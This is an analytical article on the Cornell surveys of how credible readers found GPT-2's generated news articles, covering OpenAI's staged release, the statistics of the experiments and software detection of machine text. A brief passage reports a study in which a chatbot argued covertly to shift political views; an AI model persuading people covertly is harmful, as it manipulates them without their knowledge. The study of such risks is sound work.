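# How credible readers found GPT-2's synthetic news articles

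## GPT-2, its staged release and what the readers were asked

In 2019, American readers in online surveys found news articles generated by GPT-2, a language model from the AI company OpenAI, nearly as credible as a real New York Times story. In the first published comparison, 72% of one group found a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for the Times original, but the researchers had hand-picked the most convincing articles from a larger batch. In later tests without hand-picking, readers gave higher credibility scores to articles from the two largest versions of GPT-2 than to those from a smaller one.

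When OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2, it warned that people might use it to produce fake news. It took the unusual step of holding back the stronger versions while it and outside researchers studied the danger. This led to surveys testing whether readers would believe the model's output.

### How GPT-2 continues a text

GPT-2 does one thing: given some text, it estimates what comes next. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on the model, treat the probability of a whole text *x* as a product of many small predictions:

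p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The symbols s₁ to sₙ are the words and word fragments in the text, and each factor is the probability of the next symbol given all the earlier ones. OpenAI trained the model to make these predictions on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 "karma", the site's measure of other users' approval.

To generate an article with GPT-2, a user supplies a prompt, such as the first lines of a news story. The program computes a probability for every symbol that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. For the samples in its announcement, OpenAI restricted each draw to the most probable candidates, which reduces nonsense but still leaves much to chance.

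The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine the probabilities it produces. OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2, from 124 million parameters to about 1.5 billion. More parameters generally meant better predictions. The table gives each version's score on one of the tests that Radford and colleagues ran, in which the model predicts the final word of a passage.

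| Version | Other labels in print | Final words guessed correctly | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | 46% | February 2019 |
| 355M | 345M | 55% | May 2019 |
| 774M | 762M, 724M | 60% | August 2019 |
| 1.5B | 1542M, 1558M | 63% | November 2019 |

Some GPT-2 models have more than one size label, which makes sources harder to compare. OpenAI explains on its code page that the labels 117M and 345M come from its initial miscount of the parameters. The 724M label in some tables of the Cornell researchers' appendix looks like a typo for 774M.

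GPT-2 draws each word at random, so one prompt yields a different article each time. It bases each prediction on the text so far, including the words it has already drawn, so an odd choice in the second sentence can skew the rest of the article. OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, reported that about 50% of samples were reasonable for subjects that are common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and warned of worse results on technical ones. It listed repetition, sudden changes of topic and physical impossibilities, such as fires burning under water, among the usual failures.

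The methodological *Appendix* (2020) to the Cornell studies includes a story that GPT-2 produced from a prompt about North Korea. It referred to "Kimi Jong Un" and then switched to a long passage about Easter cake and chocolate chip pancakes. Readers would easily spot that error, but others are much harder to catch. One article quoted Ted Lieu, a real member of Congress, as chairman of the "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. The sentence is grammatical and sounds like a newspaper, so a reader would need to know the committees of Congress to notice the mistake. GPT-2's training did not favour true sentences over false ones that look equally likely to appear on a web page.

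### The staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and released only the smallest version. It feared that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and generate spam. Propagandists already had people to write for them, and the worry was that a program that wrote passable text would let them produce far more of it for less money. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

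In May the company named the approach "staged release", meaning it would publish the smaller models first and the larger ones later, after time to study the risks. It released the 355M model that month and gave selected partners access to the two larger ones. The 774M model followed in August and the 1.5B model in November. Withholding the models could only delay wider access, since other groups knew how to build them. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

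Cornell was one of four research partners, and studied how susceptible people are to machine-generated disinformation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, summarises the agreement that the company drew up for such partners. A partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI cited the Cornell survey results when it explained its August and November release decisions.

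### The researchers and their publications

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain ran the reader studies. Their later Brookings commentary, *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, describes McCain as the founder of the group Politiwatch. Miles Brundage of OpenAI joined them as an author of the journal article.

The results came out in three places:

- **Foreign Affairs, August 2019.** Kreps and McCain described their first survey for a general audience. A reprint, Majalla's *Not Your Father’s Bots*, carries the text. For this survey they used the GPT-2 version that anyone could download at the time.
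- **OpenAI's report, August 2019, updated in November.** The August version summarised early results for three model sizes. The November version added a follow-up study, which Kreps and McCain wrote up themselves in an appendix.
- **The Journal of Experimental Political Science, online 20 November 2020.** This is the full academic account, with three experiments. The authors had posted a preprint in February 2020, and the print issue appeared in spring 2022.

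These are not three independent confirmations. The same small team stands behind all of them, and much of the material overlaps.

In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), Kreps, McCain and Brundage disclose that OpenAI gave them free early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, that Kreps paid for the research from her personal research funds, and that OpenAI employed Brundage. Kreps and McCain report no other ties to interested parties. Brundage was also the second-named author of OpenAI's report and helped write its May update on the release, so he had worked on the policy that the findings informed.

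It is hard to say which way that would bias the results, if at all. High credibility scores would justify OpenAI's caution in February, while a small gap between the 774M and 1.5B models would make the November release easier to defend. The data and code are in a public archive, so anyone can rerun the analysis.

### Credibility, truth, authorship and persuasion

Reading a machine-written article can raise four different questions, and accounts of the GPT-2 studies tend to confuse them.

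*Perceived credibility* is how believable readers say a text is. *Truth* is whether a text's claims match the facts, regardless of what readers think. *Authorship detection* is judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text. *Persuasion* is a change in a reader's opinions caused by a text.

If a program generates an earnings report from a company's accounts and every figure is correct, a reader who finds the report very credible is not mistaken. The same reader may fail to detect that a program wrote it and assume a journalist did, but that error doesn't mislead them about the facts in the report.

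If a person invents a story about a bank on the brink of collapse, a reader who believes it has been fooled about what matters. That reader would still pass a detection test easily, by correctly answering that a human wrote the story. Using detection scores to measure vulnerability to misinformation would therefore rank these two readers in the wrong order.

Persuasion is also distinct from credibility. The reader of the earnings report can accept every number without changing their opinion of the company, and the bank story might leave even a reader who doubts it somewhat uneasy. Kreps and colleagues report that, in the Cornell experiments, reading the generated stories did little to change people's views on policy, although many readers found the stories credible.

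The GPT-2 articles in the first experiment mixed true and false information. The prompt was the opening of a Times story of 21 May 2019 about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, the *Wise Honest*. Readers saw this opening followed by GPT-2's continuation. Because the seizure was real but the later quotations and details were mostly invented, a reader who called the result "somewhat credible" was not obviously wrong.

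In the campaign Kreps and McCain imagined, according to Majalla's reprint, a person writes a false opening and GPT-2 writes body text that makes the false event look real. Their survey used a true opening, so it could show whether GPT-2's text made a real event less credible. Keeping a real event credible is probably easier than making a fabricated one believable.

### The question the readers answered

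The respondents were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each of them read a single story. In all three experiments they then met the same item, which the *Appendix* prints in full. It began "Please describe whether the news story was" and offered four answers:

- "very credible"
- "somewhat credible"
- "not very credible"
- "not at all credible"

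Readers had no middle option and no "don't know". A headline figure such as 72% presumably combines the first two answers, so it would count a reader with mild reservations the same as one with none.

The researchers also did not tell readers what "credible" meant. In the third experiment they asked people afterwards how they had interpreted it, and Solaiman and colleagues reproduce a selection of the varied replies. One person relied on "gut feelings". Another wanted dates and sources, and marked the story down for having none. A third liked the "specifics and quotes", which are the parts of a GPT-2 article most likely to be made up. Several judged the story by whether it sounded like something President Trump or North Korea would do. A single credibility rating therefore combines judgements about style, sourcing and plausibility, with no way to separate them. In the third experiment the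 researchers also had readers rate how believable, accurate and clear the story was, which helps somewhat, but the accuracy ratings are still readers' impressions, because nobody checked the facts.

Some questions tested whether the stories persuaded readers. In the first experiment, respondents gave their opinion of North Korea and of the threat from its nuclear weapons, both before and after reading. The second experiment used stories about migrants heading for the US border. After reading, respondents said whether immigration should rise or fall and whether they favoured building more of the border wall. Respondents in every experiment also said whether they would share the story on social media.

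In the printed questionnaires, the researchers never asked readers who or what had written the text. Some readers in the second experiment saw a warning above the story that it might contain false information, doctored images and "AI-generated content", but even they then answered the ordinary credibility question.

Kreps and colleagues blur the difference between finding a text credible and detecting its origin. Their preprint calls the first experiment a test of "human detection", while the published abstract says "human perceptions". Both versions conclude that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" AI-generated from human-written text. The experiments directly show only that groups of readers gave similar credibility ratings to texts of different origin. Each reader saw one text, so nobody could compare an AI-generated text with a human-written one.

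The only evidence on whether readers suspected machine authorship is limited and comes from the open-ended replies in the third experiment. In their write-up for OpenAI's report, Kreps and McCain note that a number of respondents suspected "fake news" but none said the story lacked a human author. This suggests that the idea may not have occurred to most people in 2019. But the respondents were explaining a credibility rating, so a reader who did suspect a machine had no particular reason to mention it.

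## Selected GPT-2 articles compared with human-written news

The figures of 72% and 83% come from the first wave of the Cornell team's Experiment 1, in July 2019. Readers saw either the Times story about the *Wise Honest* or one of three GPT-2 articles that began with the same lines. GPT-2 had help from the researchers, who discarded most of its output, and from a Times reporter, who had written the opening of every article.

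### How the researchers prepared the texts

For this wave, Kreps and McCain gave the 355M model the first two paragraphs of the Times story and generated 20 continuations. They kept the three that seemed most convincing, as they explain in Majalla's reprint. Solaiman and colleagues describe a similar process for the larger models, in which the best three or four of 20 outputs were chosen.

The *Appendix* lists three grounds for rejecting an article: mistakes in grammar or spelling, factual errors such as a wrong title for a named person, and drifting off the topic. The researchers did not apply these rules strictly. The articles that readers saw contain two errors that the researchers name as examples of what they filtered out, the non-existent committee chaired by Ted Lieu and a claim that "DPRK" is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. (It stands for Democratic People's Republic of Korea.)

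The remaining 355M article has an obvious mistake. It quotes an ambassador at the United Nations on North Korea's "legitimate game-show celebrations", during which the country is apparently preparing a nuclear test. So although these were the best articles in a weak batch, a newspaper editor would have rejected them.

Kreps and McCain argue that it is fair to test only the best articles because a real propagandist would also throw out the nonsense. That seems right, but the result applies to GPT-2 together with a person who reads 20 articles to find three, and it can't show how readers would judge the model's ordinary output. The team tested that in a later experiment without hand-picking.

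The researchers describe the longer prompt, taken from the Times story, as "two sentences", but as printed it has three sentences and 92 words. The shortest of the 355M articles is about 300 words long, so nearly a third of it came from the Times. Because the GPT-2 articles and the Times story share this opening, any difference in their ratings must come from what follows. But a reader who skimmed the first paragraph and stopped would rate them the same. The questionnaire's only attention check was an unrelated item about the population of the United States, and it had no questions about what the story said, so there is no way to tell how many people read to the end.

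No comparison group read the opening alone, or the opening followed by a clumsy fake written by a person, so we don't know how low the ratings could have gone. More than half of the readers of each GPT-2 article called it credible, including the one that mentioned game shows. Perhaps most people would have said the same of almost anything that began like a Times report. Kreps and McCain offer a different explanation in their Brookings commentary. They say readers notice errors of grammar and fact but still conclude that the story is authentic.

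### The first wave

The first wave had 501 respondents, about 125 for each text. The 72% figure is for the best-rated GPT-2 article, and the worst-rated got 58%. Solaiman and colleagues report an average of about 66% for the 355M model, which would put the third article near 68%.

With groups this small, chance alone can move a percentage by several points. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true gap, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated surveys. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, in which shares p₁ and p₂ found the text credible, the usual approximation is:

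(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For the Times and the best GPT-2 article, the square root comes to about 0.052, so the margin is about 10 points either way. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives these results:

| Compared with the Times (83%) | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best 355M article (72%) | 11 points | about 1 to 21 |
| Worst 355M article (58%) | 25 points | about 14 to 36 |
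| All three 355M articles together (about 66%) | 17 points | about 9 to 25 |

Readers found the Times story more credible than the GPT-2 articles, though for the best GPT-2 article the evidence is only just strong enough to support this. The true gap for that article could be anywhere from trivial to 20 points.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the August 2019 post that accompanied the 774M release, described the samples as "almost as convincing" as real Times articles and quoted the 72%. That was the score of the most successful of three articles, which had already been picked as the best of 20. Some of that article's lead is probably luck, so choosing it after seeing the scores tends to overstate its credibility. The 17-point average gap is a better summary of how the selected 355M articles did.

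About a quarter of those who read the Times original would have shared it on social media. Kreps and McCain found no statistically significant difference in sharing between it and the GPT-2 article rated least credible. People may share a story because it is surprising or suits their politics, so a lower credibility rating does not necessarily limit how far it spreads.

### The two larger models

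After the first wave, the researchers made the task harder by giving the 774M and 1.5B models only the first sentence of the Times story for half of the articles. For the other half, they gave the models the longer opening. Readers saw four articles from each model.

Solaiman and colleagues report that readers found the articles from both models credible about 75% of the time, and that these ratings were statistically similar to those of the Times. One 774M article scored higher than the original. The selected articles were still odd in places. In one from the 774M model, North Korea is studying whether to build a nuclear-powered submarine at Japan's request.

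Kreps and colleagues, in a summary for the American Political Science Association, go further and say that readers perceived the texts from these models as "equally credible". The data can't support that, because a test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the gap is zero, and it may not even rule out a large one.

For example, if 100 people read a GPT-2 article rated 75% and another 100 read the Times story rated 83% in July, the confidence interval for the 8-point gap would run from about 3 points in GPT-2's favour to about 19 in the newspaper's. The gap would not be statistically significant, even though the interval includes a 19-point deficit, which would be larger than the average deficit in the first wave. If all four articles from a model were pooled, giving 400 readers compared with 100 for the Times story, the interval would still include a gap of about 16 points.

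Showing that two texts are about equally credible requires an equivalence test. Researchers would decide beforehand what gap is too small to matter, say 5 points, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls between −5 and 5 points. Even if both texts scored 80%, that would take about 500 readers for each.

The same uncertainty applies to the 774M article that outscored the Times. With 100 readers, a text that 80% of people would find credible can easily score 75% or 86% in a survey. Among eight articles from the two larger models, one could well have outscored the Times by luck. The article may have been as credible as the original, but a single high score is weak evidence for that.

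It is also unclear which Times readers the researchers used for this comparison. In the *Appendix* they describe each of the later waves as four GPT-2 articles with 100 readers apiece, or 400 in total, yet they count 507 respondents in one wave and 504 in the other. Those totals would fit a fifth group that read the Times story again, but the description does not mention one.

If there was no such group, the researchers compared people recruited in different weeks and lost the main benefit of randomly assigning readers to texts. The reported dates don't resolve this, because the *Appendix* places the 774M wave on 9 September in one passage and in the summer in a table, and OpenAI had already published the 774M result in August.

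### Fake news against human propaganda

The Times sets a high standard, and it isn't obviously the right one. Without a text generator, a propagandist would probably use human propaganda writers, so it makes sense to judge the danger of machine text by comparing it with their work.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) compared human-written articles with those generated by Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but trained on news articles. Grover writes a story to fit details such as a headline and the name of an outlet. Mechanical Turk workers rated how trustworthy the articles were, on a scale with a maximum of 3. Grover's articles based on propaganda headlines scored 2.42 on average, compared with 2.19 for propaganda written by people.

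Grover did less well against real journalism, as GPT-2 had in the first Cornell wave. But the propaganda result is arguably more worrying than anything in Experiment 1, because it suggests that a machine could improve on what propagandists already publish. This result does not apply directly to GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues thought that Grover's training on news made it produce believable news more reliably.

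### Stories with a political slant

Experiment 2 tested whether people believe machine-generated news more readily when it suits their politics. The ship story could not show this because few Americans have warm feelings about North Korea. The researchers recruited 1,506 people and used three stories about Central American migrants travelling to the US border, one each from the left-leaning HuffPost, the Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News.

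Each outlet's story had three versions: the original, a continuation of its first sentence by the 1.5B GPT-2 model, and the same continuation under a warning. This made nine groups of about 167 readers each. Two people ranked 20 outputs for quality, and the researchers used the top-ranked one as a best case for a propagandist. The continuation chosen for the Fox story still contains the odd phrase "law enforcement inside NASA".

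Kreps and colleagues report average credibility on a scale from 1 to 4. Democrats gave the HuffPost original 3.19 and the GPT-2 version 2.86, while Republicans gave them 2.98 and 3.00. Democrats may have noticed the drop in quality because they were more familiar with this kind of story or cared more about it, and Republicans may have been indifferent to the change.

The groups are too small to say with confidence that Democrats and Republicans reacted differently. Judging by the party shares in the whole sample, each version of the story had about 78 Democratic and 47 Republican readers. Suppose, for illustration, that individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which is plausible on a scale this short. The 95% interval would then run from a drop of about 0.1 to a drop of about 0.6 points for Democrats, and from a rise of about 0.3 to a drop of about 0.3 for Republicans.

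Ratings of the original articles differed more clearly by party. Democrats found the HuffPost story the most credible and Republicans preferred the Fox one, although the researchers had not told them the outlets. But the stories differed in subject as well as slant. HuffPost wrote about LGBTQ asylum seekers and Fox about migrants with criminal records, so the ratings may partly reflect which facts readers were willing to believe about migrants.

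### Warnings and disclosures

The warning in Experiment 2 lowered credibility only for some readers and stories. According to the team's summary for the political science association, Republicans readily accepted the warning on the HuffPost-style article, and Democrats also rated that article less credible. The warning did not change Democrats' view of the Fox-style article, which they already distrusted. In the *Appendix*, the researchers report that people who read news online at least daily responded to the warning more than others did, and that women were almost 10% more likely than men to find a story credible despite the warning.

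It is hard to know what these readers were reacting to. The warning told them "Don't be fooled" and mentioned AI-generated content last, after several other kinds of deception, and any of these could have led a reader to give a lower rating. No genuine story carried the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped people tell good reporting from bad or just made them doubt whatever appeared below it.

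Warnings about AI-generated news may make readers doubt news in general. In *Echoes of Doubt*, an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues found that information about generative AI made people less inclined to believe news. If a warning lowers trust in accurate reports as much as in false ones, readers will believe fewer false reports but wrongly doubt more accurate ones.

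Newsrooms now face the milder problem of how to tell readers that a journalist used AI on an otherwise ordinary article. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, tested such disclosures with 40 people in a laboratory. They took political and lifestyle stories from mainstream outlets and had ChatGPT either edit them lightly or write new versions. Participants read some articles with no disclosure, some with a single line about the AI, and some with a paragraph on what it had done and how human editors had checked the result.

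Only the detailed disclosure paragraph reduced participants' trust in the news and their willingness to subscribe to the fictional outlet. Both kinds of disclosure led participants to check an article's source more often. About two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version.

These disclosures did not suggest that the articles were false, so the study comes closer than the Cornell warning to isolating the effect of mentioning AI. But everyone read the undisclosed articles first, and the detailed paragraph included an address for reporting errors, which might lead readers to expect errors. Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible*, found that authorship labels alone had little effect. Participants mostly rated information labelled as AI-written and as human-written equally credible, though they slightly preferred human authors for social media posts.

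### Whether the articles changed anyone's mind

None of the stories in Experiment 2 shifted views on immigration. Among both Republicans and Democrats, opinions on immigration and the border wall were much the same whichever version people had read. Kreps and colleagues limited their conclusion to "the topics we studied".

The result is believable, but it would have been hard for any text to change readers' views under these conditions. Most Americans already had firm opinions about immigration in 2019, and each person read one short article that made no explicit argument. Readers of the left-leaning and right-leaning stories ended up with similar views, which is good evidence against a strong effect of slant. But the study had no group that read nothing about migrants, so the researchers could not rule out that all the stories had nudged people in the same direction.

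Respondents in Experiment 1 gave their opinions of North Korea before and after reading, but one of the answer options changed from "mostly favorable" to "somewhat favorable" between the two questions. Almost 90% of Americans already viewed the country unfavourably, so a hostile article could do little to lower their opinion further.

Kreps and McCain also doubt that propagandists usually aim to change minds. In the Brookings commentary, they argue that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread disinformation during the 2016 US election, wanted to entrench people's existing views. They also describe a tactic that takes fewer resources: putting out so much noise that citizens stop listening. A survey in which each person reads one article can't show much about either effect.

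More recent experiments show that AI can be very persuasive in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI outdid champion debaters and raised almost three times as much in donations as professional canvassers.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) compared open and hidden persuasion by a chatbot, with 3,160 participants. When the chatbot argued its case openly, one conversation moved opinion on an economic policy by 21 percentage points. When it made its arguments covertly over eight weeks, whenever the subject came up, opinion moved by about 1 point.

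Both studies used far stronger models than GPT-2, and a chatbot can answer the particular objection a person raises. A news article is the same for every reader, so the 21-point shift is a poor predictor of a fake article's effect, even if a current model wrote it.

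## Whether larger models wrote more credible news

Hand-picking articles makes it hard to compare models, because careful selection can make a weak model look as good as a strong one. In October 2019 the Cornell team ran Experiment 3, which compared the three larger versions of GPT-2 on output that had not been hand-picked.

The two published accounts of this experiment differ on its main result. In the account OpenAI used when it released the 1.5B model, readers found articles from the 355M model clearly less credible than those from the other models. The journal article, published a year later, reports almost no gap.

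### Articles cleaned by a script

OpenAI generated 300 articles with each model, all from the first sentence of the Times story about the *Wise Honest*. The researchers randomly chose 200 articles from each model and aimed to give every reader a different one. They recruited 203 readers for the 355M model, 199 for the 774M and 207 for the 1.5B.

A short program called StoryCleaner replaced the human editor. Kreps and colleagues print its full code in their methodological appendix. GPT-2 sometimes imitates the clutter of web pages, so the program deletes short lines containing the word "advertisement" and any line with "newsletter", "sign up" or "subscribe". This rule would also delete a reasonable paragraph about countries that "sign up" to a treaty. The program then cuts the text at the model's end-of-article marker and drops a final paragraph that breaks off mid-sentence. It doesn't check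 whether the article makes sense, so it would keep a paragraph about a war that never happened.

This comparison was fairer than Experiment 1 because it used 200 different articles per model, rather than three or four. But each article had roughly one reader, so a high rating could reflect either a good article or a generous reader. All the articles began with the same sentence, so the results concern a single news event. The experiment also included no human-written article, so it can't show how far any of the models fell short of real journalism.

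The researchers tested one model at a time, on 16 and 17 October, instead of assigning readers to models at random. The three groups of readers were similar in age, sex and party, but the share with a college degree rose from 58% in the 355M group to 64% in the 1.5B group. College graduates in Experiment 2 were generally less inclined to believe the stories, so this difference would, if anything, have lowered the largest model's score.

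A bigger worry is that readers could have rated an article without reading it. They had to open a new browser tab, type in an access key, read the article there and return to the survey. Careless ratings from people who skipped the article would make the models look more alike than they were.

### The credibility index

Readers rated how believable and how accurate the article was, and how clearly it explained the event, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The three ratings add up to between 3 and 12. The researchers rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10, which amounts to subtracting 2:

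index = believable + accurate + clear − 2

The index runs from 1 to 10, with a midpoint of 5.5. A reader who answered "somewhat" to all three questions gives the article a 7. The 1.5B model averaged 6.91, so readers on average rated its articles almost exactly "somewhat" believable, accurate and clear. The index is not a percentage and can't be compared with the 72% from Experiment 1.

The three ratings tended to rise and fall together. Kreps and colleagues measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when answers to different questions are unrelated and near 1 when they agree closely. They found values between 0.80 and 0.84. Readers may have formed one general impression of an article and used it to answer all three questions.

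The spread of individual scores can be calculated from the same figures. For three questions, the variance of the total score is 9 times the average covariance between the answers, divided by alpha. For the 355M model that is 9 × 0.366 / 0.80, or about 4.1, which gives a standard deviation of about 2 points. The results for the other two models are almost the same. With about 200 readers per model, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is about plus or minus 0.4 points.

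### Two versions of the result

Kreps and McCain first published the averages in the November 2019 report by Solaiman and colleagues. The journal article has different ones.

| Model | OpenAI's report (2019) | Journal article (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 6.65 |
| 774M | 6.72 | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 6.93 |

In the 2019 version, the 355M model trails the 774M by 0.65 points, and Kreps and McCain call it significantly less effective than both larger models. Given the margin of error above, the true gap would be between about 0.3 and 1 point. In the journal version, this gap is 0.07 points, well within the margin of error. Kreps and colleagues report overlapping confidence intervals for all three models there and call the averages statistically indistinguishable.

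Both versions report no significant difference between the 774M and 1.5B models. The larger model scored about 0.2 points higher in each, with an interval from about 0.2 points lower to 0.6 points higher.

Almost all of the difference between the two publications is in the 355M model's average, which rose by 0.58 points. The 774M average stayed the same, and the 1.5B average changed by 0.02. Excluding a few careless readers could not explain the 355M increase, because the researchers would have had to drop about 20 of the 203 readers even if everyone excluded had given the lowest possible score.

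### A test that contradicts the journal's averages

A table in the journal's appendix ought to help decide between the two versions. It reports the results of Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which compare two whole sets of scores. The more familiar t-test compares only their averages, as the research-methods blog Data Colada explains.

For each possible score, the test compares the share of each group that gave that score or a lower one. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The table resembles the output of Stata, a statistics program. According to its manual page, Stata's *ksmirnov* command lists the largest gap in each direction, with a minus sign for the second.

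For the 355M and 774M models, the two figures are 0.609 and −0.055. They mean that at some score, the share of readers who gave that score or lower was 61 percentage points higher for the 355M model than for the 774M model, and that it was never more than 5.5 points lower at any score.

These two figures put a limit on how close the averages can be. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10, the difference between two averages equals the sum of the gaps at scores 1 to 9. (At 10 both shares are 100%, so there is no gap.) One of the nine gaps is 0.609, and the other eight can't be lower than −0.055:

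difference between averages ≥ 0.609 − 8 × 0.055 ≈ 0.17

The journal's averages differ by only 0.07. If the researchers ran the test on the same index, the table and the averages can't both be right.

The 2019 difference of 0.65 points is above this minimum, but it also fits poorly with a largest gap of 61 percentage points. If both sets of scores were roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 2, averages 0.65 points apart would produce a largest gap of about 13 percentage points. A gap of 61 would require averages more than 3 points apart. The figures for the 774M and 1.5B models are consistent, since their largest gap of 5 percentage points is close to what a difference of 0.2 points would produce.

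This suggests that at least one of the analyses has an error in the 355M scores. The researchers might have put them on a different scale by mistake, but that is only a guess. The later version, published in a journal, would normally be the one to trust, but its own appendix contradicts it. The claim that readers found the 355M model's articles less credible is therefore much less certain than it looked in 2019.

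### How readers dealt with errors

Many readers told the researchers that they couldn't follow the article's logic. The average ratings were still close to "somewhat" credible, and Solaiman and colleagues quote some comments that suggest why.

One reader of an article from the 774M model "wasn't sure if the ambassadors name was correct", treating a possible mistake in the article as a gap in their own knowledge. A reader of a 1.5B article saw no reason to doubt a strange turn in foreign policy, because "All bets are off with Trump as president". A reader of a 355M article thought it "seemed very well researched".

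Other readers were less forgiving of factual errors. One rejected a 355M article in which the United States and North Korea had fought two nuclear wars. Another noticed that a 774M article had left the United States out of the UN Security Council.

The researchers chose which comments to publish and did not match them to scores, so the comments don't show how common either reaction was. The subject probably made GPT-2's articles more believable, because few Americans know the names of North Korean diplomats and real news about the country is often odd. Readers might have been much quicker to object to invented details in a story about their own town.

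### Detection by software

Text from larger GPT-2 models was also harder for software to identify. OpenAI tested a simple classifier, which adds up weighted scores for features of a text to decide whether a machine wrote it. The classifier was right 88% of the time on text from the 124M model and 74% on text from the 1.5B model. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time in both cases.

OpenAI built a much more accurate detector by further training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell the 1.5B model's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. OpenAI's November 2019 release post reported a detection rate of about 95%. Training on the largest model's output also made the detector more reliable on text from the smaller models.

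OpenAI did not think 95% accuracy was high enough for a detector to work alone. Suppose a website receives a million articles, 10,000 of them from GPT-2, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both these and the human-written ones. It would catch 9,500 of the GPT-2 articles but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five in six of the articles it flagged would be human-written. In its August post, OpenAI estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, fewer than one in ten of the flagged articles in this example would be human-written.

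The test conditions were also favourable, because the detector had been trained on text from the same model whose output it had to identify. A propagandist can train GPT-2 further on other material. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute did this with extremist writings, then tested the detector built into Grover, the news-writing model, on the results. It missed most of the generated text but almost never flagged human writing, so the Middlebury team argued that even a few flagged posts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

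Text that fools software doesn't necessarily fool people. Solaiman and colleagues describe research in which restricting GPT-2 to its most probable next words made the output harder for people to spot, but their own detectors spotted such output more easily. Lower detector accuracy on the larger models' articles is therefore not evidence that readers found those articles more credible.

### How OpenAI used the results

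In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that Cornell's first survey, together with the Grover study, made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", though it released the 774M model in the same post. But in November it wrote that Cornell's new scores made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model", because the larger model's gain over the 774M model seemed low.

These positions are compatible. The August results concerned how credible machine-written news could be, and OpenAI held back the 1.5B model for another few months. By November the 774M model was public, so the relevant question was how much more harm the 1.5B model could do. The 774M model scored 6.72 for credibility and the 1.5B model scored 6.91, so a propagandist who already had the smaller model would gain little from the larger one.

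But the experiment was too small to show that the gain was low. The interval extends to almost 0.6 points, close to the 0.65-point gain from the 355M to the 774M model, which the 2019 report treats as significant. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings might change its plans, but did not say which findings would.

Judging each model only against the one before it can also miss a large increase made up of small steps, and each release makes the next easier to defend. In the 2019 figures, the 1.5B model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355M model, a gap well outside the margin of error.

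The average score may also matter less than the number of very good articles, since a propagandist could publish only the best ones. Of the 1.5B model's readers, 38 out of 200 gave a score of 9 or 10, compared with 28 out of 200 for the 774M model. Taken at face value, these figures mean a propagandist would need to generate about five articles to get one that good with the larger model and about seven with the smaller. That would save some reading but would make little difference to a disinformation campaign.

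Kreps and McCain concluded from these counts that the best 1.5B articles were more credible than the best 774M ones. The difference is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7, so it could easily be chance. The difference between the two models was not significant in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test either, but according to Stata's manual, that test is not very powerful at detecting differences at the extremes of a distribution.

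The credibility scores were only one of OpenAI's reasons for the release. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse, and it knew that other groups could build similar models. Neither of these other reasons depends on which version of the 355M score is correct. If the journal's version is right, the 774M model's articles were little more credible than the 355M model's, which would make OpenAI's August release easier to defend on the same reasoning.

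### The forecast of diminishing gains

Kreps and colleagues expected much larger models to bring only limited further gains in credibility. Solaiman and colleagues likewise wrote that the Cornell work highlighted "diminishing returns to larger models".

There was little evidence that gains in credibility slowed as the models grew. Each step between the three models roughly doubles the number of parameters. In the 2019 figures, the first doubling adds 0.65 points and the second adds 0.19, which looks like a slowdown. That 0.46-point difference has a margin of error of about 0.7, however, so chance could account for all of it. In the journal's figures, the gains instead grow from 0.07 points to 0.21.

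The forecast also extrapolated far beyond the fourfold range of model sizes it was based on. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and people could barely tell its short news articles from human-written ones. That test measured whether people could detect machine authorship, so it doesn't directly refute a forecast about credibility.

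Credibility scores might level off even if models keep improving, because readers don't fully believe real newspapers either. In the first survey, 17% did not find the Times story credible. Once machine-written articles score about as well as genuine ones, a more capable model has little room to score higher. Experiment 3 did not include a genuine article, so it is unknown how close GPT-2 was to that point.

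In their Brookings commentary, Kreps and McCain called GPT-3 "orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-2" and, despite the forecast, expected the challenge to democratic debate to grow. A model could adapt propaganda to more outlets and audiences without making any individual article more believable.

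## Whether readers can tell that a machine wrote the news

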